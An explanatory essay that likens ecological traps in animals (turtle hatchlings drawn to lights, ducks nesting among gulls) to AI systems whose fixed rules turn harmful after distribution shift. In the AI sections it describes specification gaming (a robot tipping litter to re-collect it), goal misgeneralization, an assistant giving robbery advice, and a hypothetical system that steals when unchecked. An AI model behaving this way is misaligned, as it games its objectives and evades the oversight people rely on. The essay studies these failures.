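# Ecological traps and AI: how well-specified behavior turns harmful when the environment changes

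## A fixed rule in a changed environment

An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer, or like as well as any other, even though they do worse there than in another available habitat. Traps usually arise when a sudden environmental change, often caused by people, breaks the link between the features that attract an animal and the benefits that used to come with them. The animal keeps choosing habitats as its ancestors did. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail in a similar way when they keep doing what worked during training after their environment has changed, and the same behavior starts to cause harm.

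Sea turtle hatchlings on lit beaches are a well-studied case of a related failure. Hatchlings emerge from the sand, mostly at night, and crawl straight for water they have never seen. Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) review about a century of experiments in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* and explain that hatchlings find the sea by sight. Those with both eyes covered circle or stay put, while those that can see turn toward the brightest part of the horizon, possibly by turning until the light reaching their two eyes balances. On a dark beach, the brightest part is usually over the sea because dunes and plants darken the view inland. Lit buildings behind the beach often make the inland horizon brighter, so the hatchlings crawl into dune vegetation or onto roads, where many die of exhaustion, dehydration or predation.

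McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, measured how often this happens on one built-up stretch of Florida's Gulf coast. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 loggerhead nests between 2018 and 2023, and at least five hatchlings went astray at 377 of them (36%). Of the stray hatchlings, 39% eventually reached the water. These figures are estimates because the researchers worked from tracks in the sand, which weather and beachgoers obscure. The county has a lot of artificial light and few natural dunes, so its rate is probably not typical of beaches in general. According to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*, such disorientation kills thousands of hatchlings a year across the state.

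A few terms can describe both this case and an AI failure. The hatchling is an *agent*, which here means anything that chooses actions by a rule, such as an animal, a program or a trained model. Its *decision rule*, which AI researchers call a policy, maps what it observes to what it does. The hatchling's rule is roughly "crawl toward the brighter horizon". Brightness is a *cue*, an observable feature that an agent acts on because that feature has indicated an outcome the agent cannot observe when it chooses. The *outcome* here is reaching the sea and, later, surviving and reproducing. Biologists call the expected level of survival and reproduction *fitness*. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what follows from its actions, which on the beach includes the sky, the dunes and the lamps.

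The hatchling's rule depends on shape as well as brightness, but a large enough difference in brightness overrides shape. Hatchlings steer away from dark silhouettes and from patterns of light and shadow like those that dune plants make. In one set of experiments that Witherington and colleagues describe, hatchlings had black and white stripes on one side and an evenly lit surface on the other. They headed away from the stripes even when the striped side was twice as bright. When it was three times as bright, they lost any consistent direction, and when it was five times as bright, most of them crawled toward the stripes.

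Natural light rarely overrides the other cues that hatchlings use to find the sea. The moon is a much stronger source than any porch lamp, but it also lights the sky, the water and the sand, so no direction is much brighter than the rest. When it sets on the landward side of a beach, the brightest direction can be inland, and hatchlings with a clear view have still found the sea. In the same test, hatchlings looking through a screen of wax paper, which let them make out brightness but not shapes, headed roughly for the moon. A lamp near the nest is close and lights little besides itself, so its direction is much brighter than the others, and that brightness overrides the other cues. This fits McNally and colleagues' finding of more disorientation on nights with less moonlight, when there was less natural light to compete with the lamps.

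### Why agents act on cues

A sea turtle hatchling relies on brightness because it cannot directly observe which way the sea is. Most agents are in a similar position. Robertson and Hutto (2006) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* that an animal often has to choose before it can see the consequences. They imagine an insect-eating bird that settles where the vegetation looks fresh and green. The bird needs a place that will have plenty of insects later in the season, but in spring it can see only the leaves, because the insects have not yet appeared. If green leaves have gone with plentiful insects for long enough, natural selection will have favored birds that use green leaves to choose where to settle, without any bird needing to understand the connection.

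A quick rule that is usually right can work better than a careful one, because waiting for better information is also risky. Hatchlings have limited energy and predators hunt them on the sand, so one that stopped to check whether the bright horizon was the sea would often die while checking.

How often a rule of this kind is right depends on *cue reliability*, the probability that the outcome is good given that the cue is present. Reliability need not be close to one for the rule to be useful. Even on natural beaches the seaward direction is not always the brightest, yet the rule has served turtles. Its reliability depends on how sea, sky and dunes are arranged, and nothing inside the hatchling maintains it, so a hotel can change it overnight. A *decoupling* is a change in the environment that breaks the relation between a cue and the outcome it used to indicate. The change can be in the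 cue, in the conditions behind the outcome, or in both.

### How biologists arrived at the idea

The term "ecological trap" goes back to ducks on the islands of Miquelon Lake in Alberta. Vermeer (1968), in *Ecological Aspects of Ducks Nesting in High Densities Among Larids*, found large numbers of them nesting among gulls (larids are gulls and terns). In 1964 he followed clutches of the two most common species, gadwall and lesser scaup. About 90% of the clutches hatched, but no ducklings lived long enough to fly. The shores had no cover, and California gulls swallowed the ducklings as soon as they entered the water.

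Dwernychuk and Boag (1972), in *Ducks nesting in association with gulls*, studied the same lake over three years and named the pattern. They found that the gulls protected the nests by keeping other egg-eating birds off the islands, and they estimated that more than 90% of the eggs would have hatched without the disturbance from their own trapping. The harm came in the first week after hatching, when duckling deaths rose with the number of gulls and survival fell to zero as the colony approached 500 pairs.

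*All that glitters is not gold* (Herrando-Pérez, 2011) retells the explanation that Dwernychuk and Boag proposed for why ducks would settle in such a place. When the islands emerged from the lake in the mid-twentieth century, common terns colonized them first. Terns defend their nests fiercely against crows and magpies, and ducks nesting among them shared the protection. Gulls later replaced the terns, but the ducks kept treating noisy white birds as a sign of safety. Nobody watched this preference form, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, but earlier observations by Vermeer support it. In 1964, two pairs of lesser scaup and two pairs of pintail nested beside a small tern colony at the tip of another island in the lake. The next year, the only tern clutch on that island was about 300 feet away, and the only duck clutches on the island, two scaup and two pintail, were within 15 feet of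 it. Four nests a year is very little data, but the ducks seem to have chosen their nest sites for the terns rather than for the ground itself.

*Avian Nest Dispersion and Fledging Success in Field‐Forest Ecotones* (Gates and Gysel, 1978) extended the idea from one unusual colony to a common kind of landscape. An ecotone is a zone where two habitats meet, in this case field and forest in a Michigan wildlife area. Gates and Gysel followed the nests of 21 songbird species there over two seasons. More than half the nests were within 15 meters of the edge, and the closer a nest was to the edge, the less likely its young were to fledge. The main causes were predators and the brown-headed cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Gates and Gysel suggested that these abrupt edges, which people had made recently, were unlike the places where the birds had evolved.

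Both founding studies show animals doing badly where they nest, but they don't establish whether the animals preferred to nest there. Robertson and Hutto later reviewed the literature and found no adequate measure of preference in either study. Many nests at a forest edge may mean that birds prefer edges, or that stronger rivals have taken the better sites.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, extended the idea beyond habitat choice. Animals also use cues to decide when to breed or migrate and what to eat, and a sudden change can make any of these cues misleading. They called the wider class *evolutionary traps*, in which a rapid change makes a formerly adaptive response to a cue harmful. The hatchling on a lit beach is therefore in an evolutionary trap but, strictly speaking, not an ecological one, because it is choosing which direction to crawl,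 not where to live.

### The same problem in trained systems

The AI systems discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on *weights*, a large set of numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. During *training*, an automatic procedure sets the weights by running the system on many examples or trials, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights to improve the score. The *objective* is the quantity that this procedure is set up to improve. When a system learns by acting, as in a game, the score is a *reward*, a number that the system receives after its actions. *Deployment* is the use of the trained system for its actual work. Developers often freeze the weights at that point, so using the system no longer changes them.

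Natural selection shaped the hatchling's rule over many generations, somewhat as training shapes a model's weights. One difference is that people choose the training objective, whereas nobody chose fitness. If people choose a bad objective, the system may do harm even if its environment hasn't changed.

A mail filter might learn from years of a company's mail to let through any message from the company's own addresses. This is a sensible rule because such messages have almost always been harmless. If a thief then obtains an employee's password and uses the account to ask the accounts department to pay a false invoice, the filter lets the message through. The filter relies on the internal address as a cue that a message is safe, but after the theft that cue is no longer reliable. Like the bird in spring, the filter cannot observe the outcome when it makes the choice.

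AI researchers have two terms for changes of this sort. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. *Nonstationarity* is change over time in how observations, actions and outcomes are related. The mail filter faces both, but either can occur without the other. A model that learned to read X-rays at one hospital faces a distribution shift when it is used at another with different machines, even if nothing at either hospital has changed. A system that forecasts demand for heating operates in conditions that change every few months, but if its training data covered many years, next winter may involve no distribution shift.

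### What it means for the agent to stay the same

When we say a trapped agent has not changed, we mean only that it still responds to the same observation with the same action. Let the decision rule be a function π, so that an agent that observes *o* takes the action *a* = π(*o*). The agent is unchanged if, for every observation it could receive, π(*o*) is the same before and after the environment changes. If the rule involves chance, the probability of each action given *o* must stay the same.

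A fixed rule can produce very different behavior when the environment changes. A hatchling that crawls toward a parking lot is applying the same rule as hatchlings on dark beaches, but to a different scene. According to Witherington and colleagues, artificial light mostly does not change how soon, how often or how vigorously hatchlings crawl, but it does change whether they reach the sea.

Memory complicates the definition. A chatbot with frozen weights answers the same question differently at the start of a conversation and after twenty exchanges, because the earlier exchanges are part of its input. The observation *o* therefore has to include whatever the agent has available from its past. Taken to the extreme, this would mean that no agent ever changes its rule, since one could treat the whole training procedure as the rule and each round of retraining as its response to more input. For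 AI systems, it is sensible to treat the agent as the same if its weights and the software around them are the same. Animals have no equally clear boundary. A bird that abandons a type of nest site after losing a brood there has learned something, but whether it now follows a new rule or the old one with more information depends partly on how one describes it. Most of this difficulty doesn't arise for newly emerged hatchlings, because their sea-finding is innate and they have had almost no time to learn.

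Engineers can easily test whether a frozen model still follows the same rule by rerunning it on old inputs and comparing the results with the original outputs. For animals, biologists have to rely on less direct evidence, such as how other members of the species behave where the environment has not changed.

A system that becomes harmful because someone retrained it doesn't meet the definition of an ecological trap. If a company trains a polite chatbot further on abusive text and it becomes abusive, the company has given it a new rule, and the explanation of the harm starts with that change. In a trap, the agent still follows the rule that used to work but its environment has changed, so inspecting the agent alone would reveal nothing new.

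## How a reliable cue stops indicating a good outcome

An agent that keeps following the same rule can start to do badly when its environment changes. Robertson and Hutto distinguish three ways in which a habitat can become a trap. Its cues can change so that it attracts more animals, while its quality (how well animals survive and reproduce there) stays the same. Its quality can fall while its cues stay the same. Or a single change can make the habitat more attractive and also lower its quality.

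To illustrate a change in cues alone, Robertson and Hutto imagine an animal that judges habitats by shrub density. It can settle in a poor area with few shrubs or a better area with more. A restoration program then plants shrubs in the poor area until the two look the same, but the poor area is still worse to live in. The animal cannot tell them apart, so it is equally likely to settle in either, which makes this an *equal-preference trap*. If the program plants so many shrubs that the poor area has more than any natural habitat, the animal prefers the poor area. Robertson and Hutto call this a *severe trap*.

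Their other illustration is an insect-eating bird that settles where the leaves look fresh and green. Forest managers spray part of its habitat with insecticide. The sprayed leaves look as green as before, so the bird is equally likely to settle in either part, but the sprayed part will have few insects when the bird needs them. This is an equal-preference trap, because the habitat's quality has changed without changing the cue. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look even fresher, the bird prefers the sprayed part and the trap is severe.

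Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to harm a population more than equal-preference traps do, because severe traps draw animals away from better habitat. If an equal-preference trap makes up a tenth of the available habitat, roughly a tenth of the animals will settle in it. A severe trap of the same size can fill up before any animals settle elsewhere.

A fall in quality can produce a severe trap even when no cue changes. If the birds' favorite forest loses its insects while a second-best forest keeps them, the birds will still go to their favorite first. In the sprayed forest, the trap is severe only when the cue changes too, because the forest's two parts were equally attractive to begin with.

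### Cues stronger than any in nature

The overplanted shrubs are a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles. The term comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes how male sticklebacks, small fish that fight rivals with red undersides, ignored a real male to attack a dummy redder than any natural fish. Gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill, can make a similar mistake. According to Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed in 1950 that an extremely long, thin model of a herring gull's bill drew more pecks than a normal one.

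Part of the explanation is that natural selection can only shape responses to cues that a species encounters. In *Evolution and behavioural responses to human-induced rapid environmental change*, Sih, Ferrari and Harris borrow a comparison from Ghalambor and colleagues, who liken an animal's range of responses to a string. Selection holds the string taut across the conditions the species has lived in, but very little holds it in place beyond them.

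Suppose no stickleback has ever been redder than 10 on some scale. A male that always attacks the redder of two fish will fight the same rivals as a male that follows this rule only up to a redness of 10, so selection cannot favor either rule. The two males would behave differently only if someone lowered a dummy with a redness of 15 into the tank. This explains why selection didn't prevent the exaggerated response, but not why the response keeps rising past the natural range instead of leveling off.

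People also produce such cues by accident. Sih and colleagues mention a photograph of a male beetle trying to mate with a brown beer bottle. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt because the polarized light it reflects can attract them more than the light reflected by water. The lamp behind a turtle beach is a similar case.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how differently these changes can look to someone watching the agent. Consider an agent that chooses among 1,000 sites, 100 of which have a certain cue. Its rule is to accept every site with the cue and refuse the rest. A good site is worth +10, a bad site is worth −20, and refusing is worth 0. Of the 100 sites with the cue, 90 are good, so the cue's reliability is 0.9 and accepting is worth, on average,

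0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7.

If the cue's reliability is *r*, accepting is better than refusing when 10*r* − 20(1 − *r*) > 0, which means *r* > 2/3. The cue can therefore become quite a bit less reliable before the rule does harm.

Now change the world in three ways, starting from the original situation each time:

- **Look-alikes appear.** Another 100 sites, all of them bad, acquire the cue. Only 90 of the 200 sites with the cue are now good, and accepting is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 20 = −6.5.
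- **Good sites turn bad.** Forty of the 90 good sites deteriorate but keep the cue. Accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.
- **Bad sites become costlier.** The same 90 sites are good, but a bad one now costs 100. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

| | Sites with the cue | Good sites among them | Reliability | Break-even reliability | Average value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
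| Original situation | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | +7 |
| Look-alikes appear | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −6.5 |
| Good sites turn bad | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −5 |
| Bad sites become costlier | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −1 |

The problem is least obvious when the bad sites become more harmful. Nine choices in ten still turn out well, but the tenth now does more harm than the other nine do good. The cue is as reliable as before, but its reliability would now have to be slightly above 0.9 for following it to be worthwhile. In Robertson and Hutto's scheme, this is a fall in quality with an unchanged cue, as when good sites turn bad, because in both cases a site with the cue is worth less on average than it was.

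Suppose someone monitors the agent by recording only what it observes. When the look-alikes appear, the number of sites with the cue doubles, and the monitor can notice. In the other two cases there are still 100 such sites and they look the same as before, so the record doesn't show the change. Even the doubling doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because the count would also have doubled if the 100 new sites had all been good, and accepting would then have become more valuable (+8.5).

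The monitor has to find out how the choices turned out to notice that good sites have become bad, which may take a while. If bad sites have become more harmful, it also has to measure how bad the bad outcomes are, because the ratio of good to bad outcomes is still nine to one.

The average value of a choice also doesn't determine how a whole population will fare. Adding look-alikes gives the worst average in the table but leaves all 90 good sites intact, whereas turning good sites bad leaves only 50. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, found that this kind of difference can decide whether a population survives. They simulated migratory birds in a landscape with two habitats, where the population could grow by about 7% a year in one and 2% in the other. The birds tended to settle in the better one. After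 20 simulated years, the researchers either made the better habitat so poor that birds there no longer replaced themselves, or turned unused land into an equally poor imitation of it. The amount of trap habitat was the same in both versions.

Over the next 100 years, the simulated bird populations died out more often when the good habitat had deteriorated than when imitations had been added, because adding imitations left some of the good habitat in place. The difference was partly due to the lower average quality of the landscape after the best habitat was ruined. When Fletcher and colleagues made that average equal in both cases, the difference became smaller but did not disappear. They note that nobody knows how common each type of trap is in nature.

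### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between types of distribution shift. Let *x* be what a system observes and *y* the outcome it is trying to predict. The probability of seeing a particular *x* together with a particular *y* is

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*),

where p(*x*) is how often the system sees that input and p(*y* | *x*) is how likely the outcome is, given the input. In a *covariate shift*, p(*x*) changes and p(*y* | *x*) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). If a hospital starts to treat more elderly patients, a model that reads its X-rays will see a different mix of images, but a given image may still indicate the same disease. In a *concept shift*, p(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input no longer means the same thing. The mail filter faces a concept shift when a thief takes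 over an employee's account.

In the worked example, good sites turning bad is a pure concept shift. The cue is as common as before, at 100 sites in 1,000, but the probability that a site with the cue is good falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If bad sites instead become more harmful, that is neither kind of shift when *y* only records whether a site is good or bad, because both probabilities stay the same. It is a concept shift when *y* is the payoff.

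The look-alikes are harder to classify because the type of shift depends on what the agent can observe. For an agent that sees only whether the cue is present, the share of sites with the cue doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability that such a site is good halves from 0.9 to 0.45. Both the inputs and their relation to the outcome have changed, so this agent faces a concept shift.

Now suppose the original sites have a smell that the look-alikes lack, and a second agent can detect it. This agent can distinguish sites that give the first agent the same input. A site with both the cue and the smell is good with probability 0.9, before and after the change. A site with the cue but no smell is always bad, and would have been bad before the change if any had existed. The only difference is how often the second agent meets sites without the smell, so it faces a covariate shift, even though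 the world changed in the same way for both agents.

The agent without a sense of smell has to treat all 200 sites alike, so the best it can do is refuse them all and get 0. The other agent could accept only the sites with the smell and go back to earning +7 on each. But it may have learned to ignore the smell, because every site with the cue also had the smell before the look-alikes appeared, and a rule that ignored the smell did just as well as one that checked for it. In that case, it will accept the look-alikes even though it has the information to reject them.

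### How past mistakes set the threshold

The cue in the worked example is either present or absent, but most cues vary in strength. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* gives the example of a rustle of leaves, which could be the wind or a predator. An animal never gets to eat if it runs from every rustle, but it is likely to die young if it ignores them all. *Signal detection theory* is the mathematics of deciding how strong a cue must be to justify a response.

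In the standard version, which Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use as their starting point, an animal receives a signal of strength *x*. Signals tend to be stronger when there is danger, but weak signals sometimes come from predators and strong ones from harmless things. The animal does best to flee whenever the signal is above a threshold *x*ₜ, which satisfies

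P(*x*ₜ | danger) / P(*x*ₜ | safety) = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a needless flight / cost of a missed predator].

The left side is how much more likely a signal of exactly that strength is in danger than in safety, and it rises as the signal gets stronger. On the right, *p* is the probability of danger before the animal has noticed anything. The threshold should be higher when predators are rarer, and lower when missing a predator does more harm relative to fleeing needlessly. The break-even reliability of 2/3 in the worked example follows from the same reasoning, because a bad site loses twice what a good one gains, so the agent should accept only if the odds of a good site are better than two to one.

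The relative harm of fleeing needlessly and missing a predator can greatly change the best threshold for fleeing. Suppose, as in the model by Trimmer and colleagues, that signals average 0 in safety and 2 in danger, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that one situation in ten is dangerous. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the best threshold would be about 2.1. The animal would flee needlessly in about 2% of safe situations and fail to flee from 54% of predators. If missing a predator were 100 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly, the best threshold would be about −0.2. The animal would then flee in 58% of safe situations and miss only about 1% of predators. It would look very nervous, but both animals would be doing the best they could with the same senses.

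Everything on the right side of the equation describes the environment in which the threshold evolved, so an animal in a new environment still uses a threshold suited to the old one. Sih and colleagues use this to explain why some prey recognize a newly introduced predator and others don't. Prey that had trouble escaping their native predators were likely to die if they missed one, so they tend to react to general signs of danger, such as any large moving animal. Prey that could easily get away at the last moment could wait for more specific signs. The prey that react to general signs are more likely to flee from an unfamiliar predator, but also to waste time fleeing from something harmless. Sih and colleagues also cite island species that failed to respond to humans, some of which are now extinct. If an island has had no predators for a very long time, *p* is close to zero and almost no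 signal is strong enough to make fleeing worthwhile.

Engineers face the same choice when they turn a model's score into a decision. A mail filter might score each message by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The company then has to choose the score at which to block a message, based on how much it costs to block a real invoice and how much it costs to pay a false one. If thieves start sending invoices for ten times as much money, the old cutoff lets too many through, even though the filter makes exactly as many mistakes as before. As when bad sites become more harmful, the company would not see the problem in the filter's accuracy.

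An inherited threshold can also do harm when the newcomers are safe. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) notes that after rapid change, animals may avoid good or harmless things as well as approach bad ones. Trimmer and colleagues modeled animals that treat harmless newcomers, such as tourists, as possible predators. In each period, a simulated animal either forages and gains a unit of energy or hides and loses one, and it reproduces when it has saved enough. The tourists never hurt the animals, and the animals never starve, but they die younger than they did before the tourists came. Hiding from tourists uses up their energy, and once it runs low they have to forage even when a real predator may be near. Their reproduction may fall even more than their lifespan, because they rarely save enough energy to breed. When Trimmer and colleagues also halved the number of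 real predators, the animals lived longer than before but had fewer offspring within a certain range of tourist numbers.

Adjusting the threshold helped surprisingly little. In one example, the animals met the newcomers with a probability of 0.225, and their expected number of offspring fell by about 75%. After they evolved the best possible thresholds for the new conditions, that number was still more than 60% below the original level. The animals needed a better way to tell tourists from predators, which a new threshold does not provide. Detection theorists call this ability *discriminability* and an animal's readiness to respond its *bias*. Refusing all 200 sites in the worked example also changes bias and only stops the losses, whereas detecting the smell increases discriminability and restores the gains.

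When new species arrive, animals that could easily tell danger from safety in the past can do worse than those that found it hard. If safe and dangerous signals rarely overlapped, a strong signal almost always meant a predator, and fleeing was nearly always right. Trimmer and colleagues found that such animals can do particularly badly when harmless newcomers have strong signals. Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, reached a similar conclusion about dangerous newcomers.

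The standard theory also allows only two actions, which is simpler than most animals' lives. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) describes animals that can approach, avoid or ignore what they meet. This makes it possible to separate severe mistakes from moderate ones. For example, walking up to a predator is usually worse than failing to notice it.

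A more serious problem is that the standard theory treats each decision as if it were the only one. It implies that animals from places with many predators should be quicker to flee. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show that the opposite can be true when an animal has to decide repeatedly. An animal can run from a doubtful signal and eat later if predators are rare. If predators are common, eating later will be just as dangerous and the animal will be hungrier, so it may do better to keep eating unless the signal is very strong.

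This reversal depends on the danger being persistent. If the danger is likely to pass soon, waiting is worthwhile, and heavy predation should make animals more cautious. When Trimmer and colleagues added other causes of death, such as disease, to the model, animals did best to become more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, and then bolder again as predators became very common. Knowing only that a species evolved among many predators is therefore not enough to predict whether it will run from tourists.

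## Traps, bad specifications and wrongly learned goals

Many animals live in poor habitat without being in an ecological trap, and many AI systems do harm even though their environment has not changed. Distinguishing these cases from traps matters because they need different remedies.

### Poor habitats that are not traps

A *sink* is a habitat where deaths outnumber births, so its population would die out without newcomers from elsewhere. Animals often live in sinks because they cannot get into better habitat. One study that Robertson and Hutto reviewed describes older geese keeping young ones out of native habitat, which left the young birds on farmland with little food. Their presence on the farmland doesn't show that they prefer it.

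Animals avoid a sink, so they settle there only once the good habitat nearby is full, whereas they fill a severe trap first. *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* warns that population models built around sinks can therefore be too optimistic about a population that faces a trap.

Animals can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a habitat where they would do well. Patten and Kelly (2010) introduced the term *perceptual trap* for this in *Habitat selection and the perceptual trap*. One example is the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the American plains. Land managers spray its scrubby grassland with herbicide to grow more grass for cattle, and the hens then tend to nest elsewhere. Yet hens that nest on sprayed land lay about as many eggs and succeed about as often as hens on unsprayed land. A mail filter that blocks harmless messages makes a similar mistake.

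Sometimes a decision turns out badly because no better option exists. If forest managers sprayed insecticide on every tree for miles, insect-eating birds would still settle among green leaves and raise few young, but no other choice would be better. Their problem would be a lack of habitat, which a better decision rule would not solve. Similarly, a navigation program that sends a driver into a traffic jam has not picked a bad route if every road is jammed.

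A trap also requires that the behavior was once adaptive. ProSocial World (2024), an organization that applies evolutionary science to social problems, describes traps as a subtype of *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait does harm in a new environment that it did not do in the old one. Mismatch is the broader class because it includes traits that were never adaptations.

### AI failures that are not traps

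Many AI failures don't meet that condition. In *specification gaming*, a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the objective its designers wrote. If a cleaning robot earns a point for every piece of litter it picks up, it may learn to tip over the wastebasket and pick up the same litter again. The objective was wrong from the start, so the robot would do this even in the building where it was trained.

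A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. A *proxy goal* leads to the same actions as the intended goal in some environments and different actions in others. If both goals led to the same actions throughout training, the system could have learned either. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new environment. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

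In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and a second bot always showed it that order. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it lost points and could observe the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

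Getting stuck is a *loss of competence*, as when turtle hatchlings have their eyes covered. Hatchlings on a lit beach still crawl competently, but in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues point out that competent failures can be much worse. In the sphere world, an agent that does nothing or moves at random would usually score 0 or 1, but one that follows the wrong guide scores far below zero.

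Of these failures, goal misgeneralization is the most like a trap, because a rule that used to produce good outcomes does harm in a new environment. But Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, perhaps after a little further tuning. In the worked example with look-alikes, the agent without a sense of smell lacks that capability, so it is in a trap but has not misgeneralized a goal. The agent that learned to ignore the smell may be in a trap and also have misgeneralized a goal.

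Goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell from specification gaming. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would explain how best to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, but OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers during training to put helpfulness first. If those raters would still have preferred a refusal, the model learned the wrong goal from sound ratings; otherwise, the ratings were at fault. Deciding between the two requires knowing how people would have rated answers they may never have seen.

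An adversary can also deliberately break the link between a cue and its outcome, as a thief does by sending a false invoice from an employee's account. Robertson and Hutto note that mimicry and brood parasitism depend on such deception. Cowbirds, for example, lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which follow the rule of caring for whatever is in their nest. People also use deception against pests, and Robertson and colleagues (2017) find that deliberately set evolutionary traps are effective and can be specific to the target species.

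A forged cue can create a trap just as an accidental one can, because the two look the same to the agent. But a forger can respond to the remedy. If the company's filter starts checking the bank details on every invoice, the thief can look for another weakness, whereas the shine of asphalt doesn't change when mayflies learn to avoid it.

### Can an agent lose its alignment without changing?

An AI system is *aligned*, roughly speaking, if it does what people want or need it to do. Traps suggest an argument that a system can stop being aligned while remaining exactly the same:

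1. The agent follows the same decision rule as before.
2. In its earlier environment that rule produced good outcomes, so the agent was aligned.
3. In its present environment the rule does harm, so the agent is not aligned.
4. Therefore, the agent lost its alignment without changing.

The argument has an unstated premise that alignment depends on how an agent's rule works out in the agent's actual environment. On this *relational view*, an agent can become misaligned when its environment changes, even if its rule stays the same, just as a key stops fitting when someone changes the lock.

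On the *dispositional view*, an aligned agent is one that would behave well across a range of environments, including some it has never met. Alignment is then like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if it never leaves its bubble wrap. This makes the second premise false, because good outcomes in one environment don't show that the agent was aligned, and the change revealed that it never was.

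Some notation shows how close the two views are. Let V(π, E) be the average value of the outcomes when an agent follows rule π in environment E, and suppose any value above zero is good enough.

- **Relational view:** the agent is aligned in E if V(π, E) > 0.
- **Dispositional view:** the agent is aligned if V(π, E) > 0 for every E in some range R.

Accepting every site with the cue was worth +7 per site at first and −6.5 after the look-alikes appeared. On the relational view, the agent was aligned until the look-alikes appeared. On the dispositional view, whether it was aligned depends on which environments R includes. If R includes a world with look-alikes, the agent was never aligned. If R leaves that world out, the agent is still aligned while it loses 6.5 at every site it accepts, which is an odd thing to say. If R contains only the present environment, the two views are the same. Much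 of the dispute is therefore about how wide R should be.

**The case for the relational view** starts from the fact that no useful agent behaves well everywhere. For any rule that acts on a cue, someone can describe a world in which the cue means the opposite. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a universally aligned advanced AI is no more realistic than a universally aligned human, because an agent's behavior emerges from its interaction with its environment. If R is very wide, no useful agent counts as aligned, so the word can't distinguish one useful agent from another.

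*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the environment as part of the alignment problem, because an agent can learn bad behavior from a badly designed environment. This gives limited support to the comparison with ecological traps. The paper covers agents that learn from their environment or undergo selection in it, so the agents or their populations change, whereas a trapped agent keeps following the same rule.

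The case for the dispositional view is that people mostly ask whether a system is aligned before they rely on it, when they need to know what it will do in untried situations. The relational view also makes alignment too easy to achieve. On that view, a system that would steal money whenever nobody was checking the accounts is aligned for as long as somebody checks.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) draws the dispositional view from Aristotle, who saw good character as a stable disposition and not just a record of good acts. Zare argues that evaluators' approval of a system's outputs is not enough to establish alignment without evidence that the system's dispositions hold up under disturbance, distribution shift and changed incentives.

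The two sides may also be talking about different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that calling something aligned means that it agrees with something else, so one has to ask what is being aligned, and to what. They discuss three candidates for what is being aligned: the behavior that developers can measure on particular tasks, the deployed system in its social setting, and the target that a very capable future system would optimize for. If it is the deployed system in its setting, a new setting can undo alignment with no change to the model, whereas an optimization target can stay the same however the setting changes.

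*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) avoids the dispute with a third usage. It assumes that a model meets an agreed specification and counts as aligned, then argues that this is not sufficient, because people deploy such models in an open world that the models themselves change. The simplest policy is to state the conditions under which a system is reliable. On either view, a company learns more from "This filter is reliable unless somebody steals an employee's password" than from "aligned" or "misaligned".

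### Testing and responsibility

People who take the relational view will test a system where it operates and retest it whenever conditions change, while those who take the dispositional view will vary the conditions before release and look for ones in which the system fails. Both kinds of testing are useful, but neither covers conditions that nobody thought to include.

If a system passes 300 test cases drawn at random from a fixed set of conditions, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such cases. This estimate doesn't apply to cases from any other set. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) develop a much more general theory of this kind, in which many specific requirements stand in for what people want from a system. They show how much independent evaluation is needed to establish alignment across the requirements represented.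 They leave open how to choose requirements that capture people's intentions, and when learning will carry over to requirements the system has not encountered.

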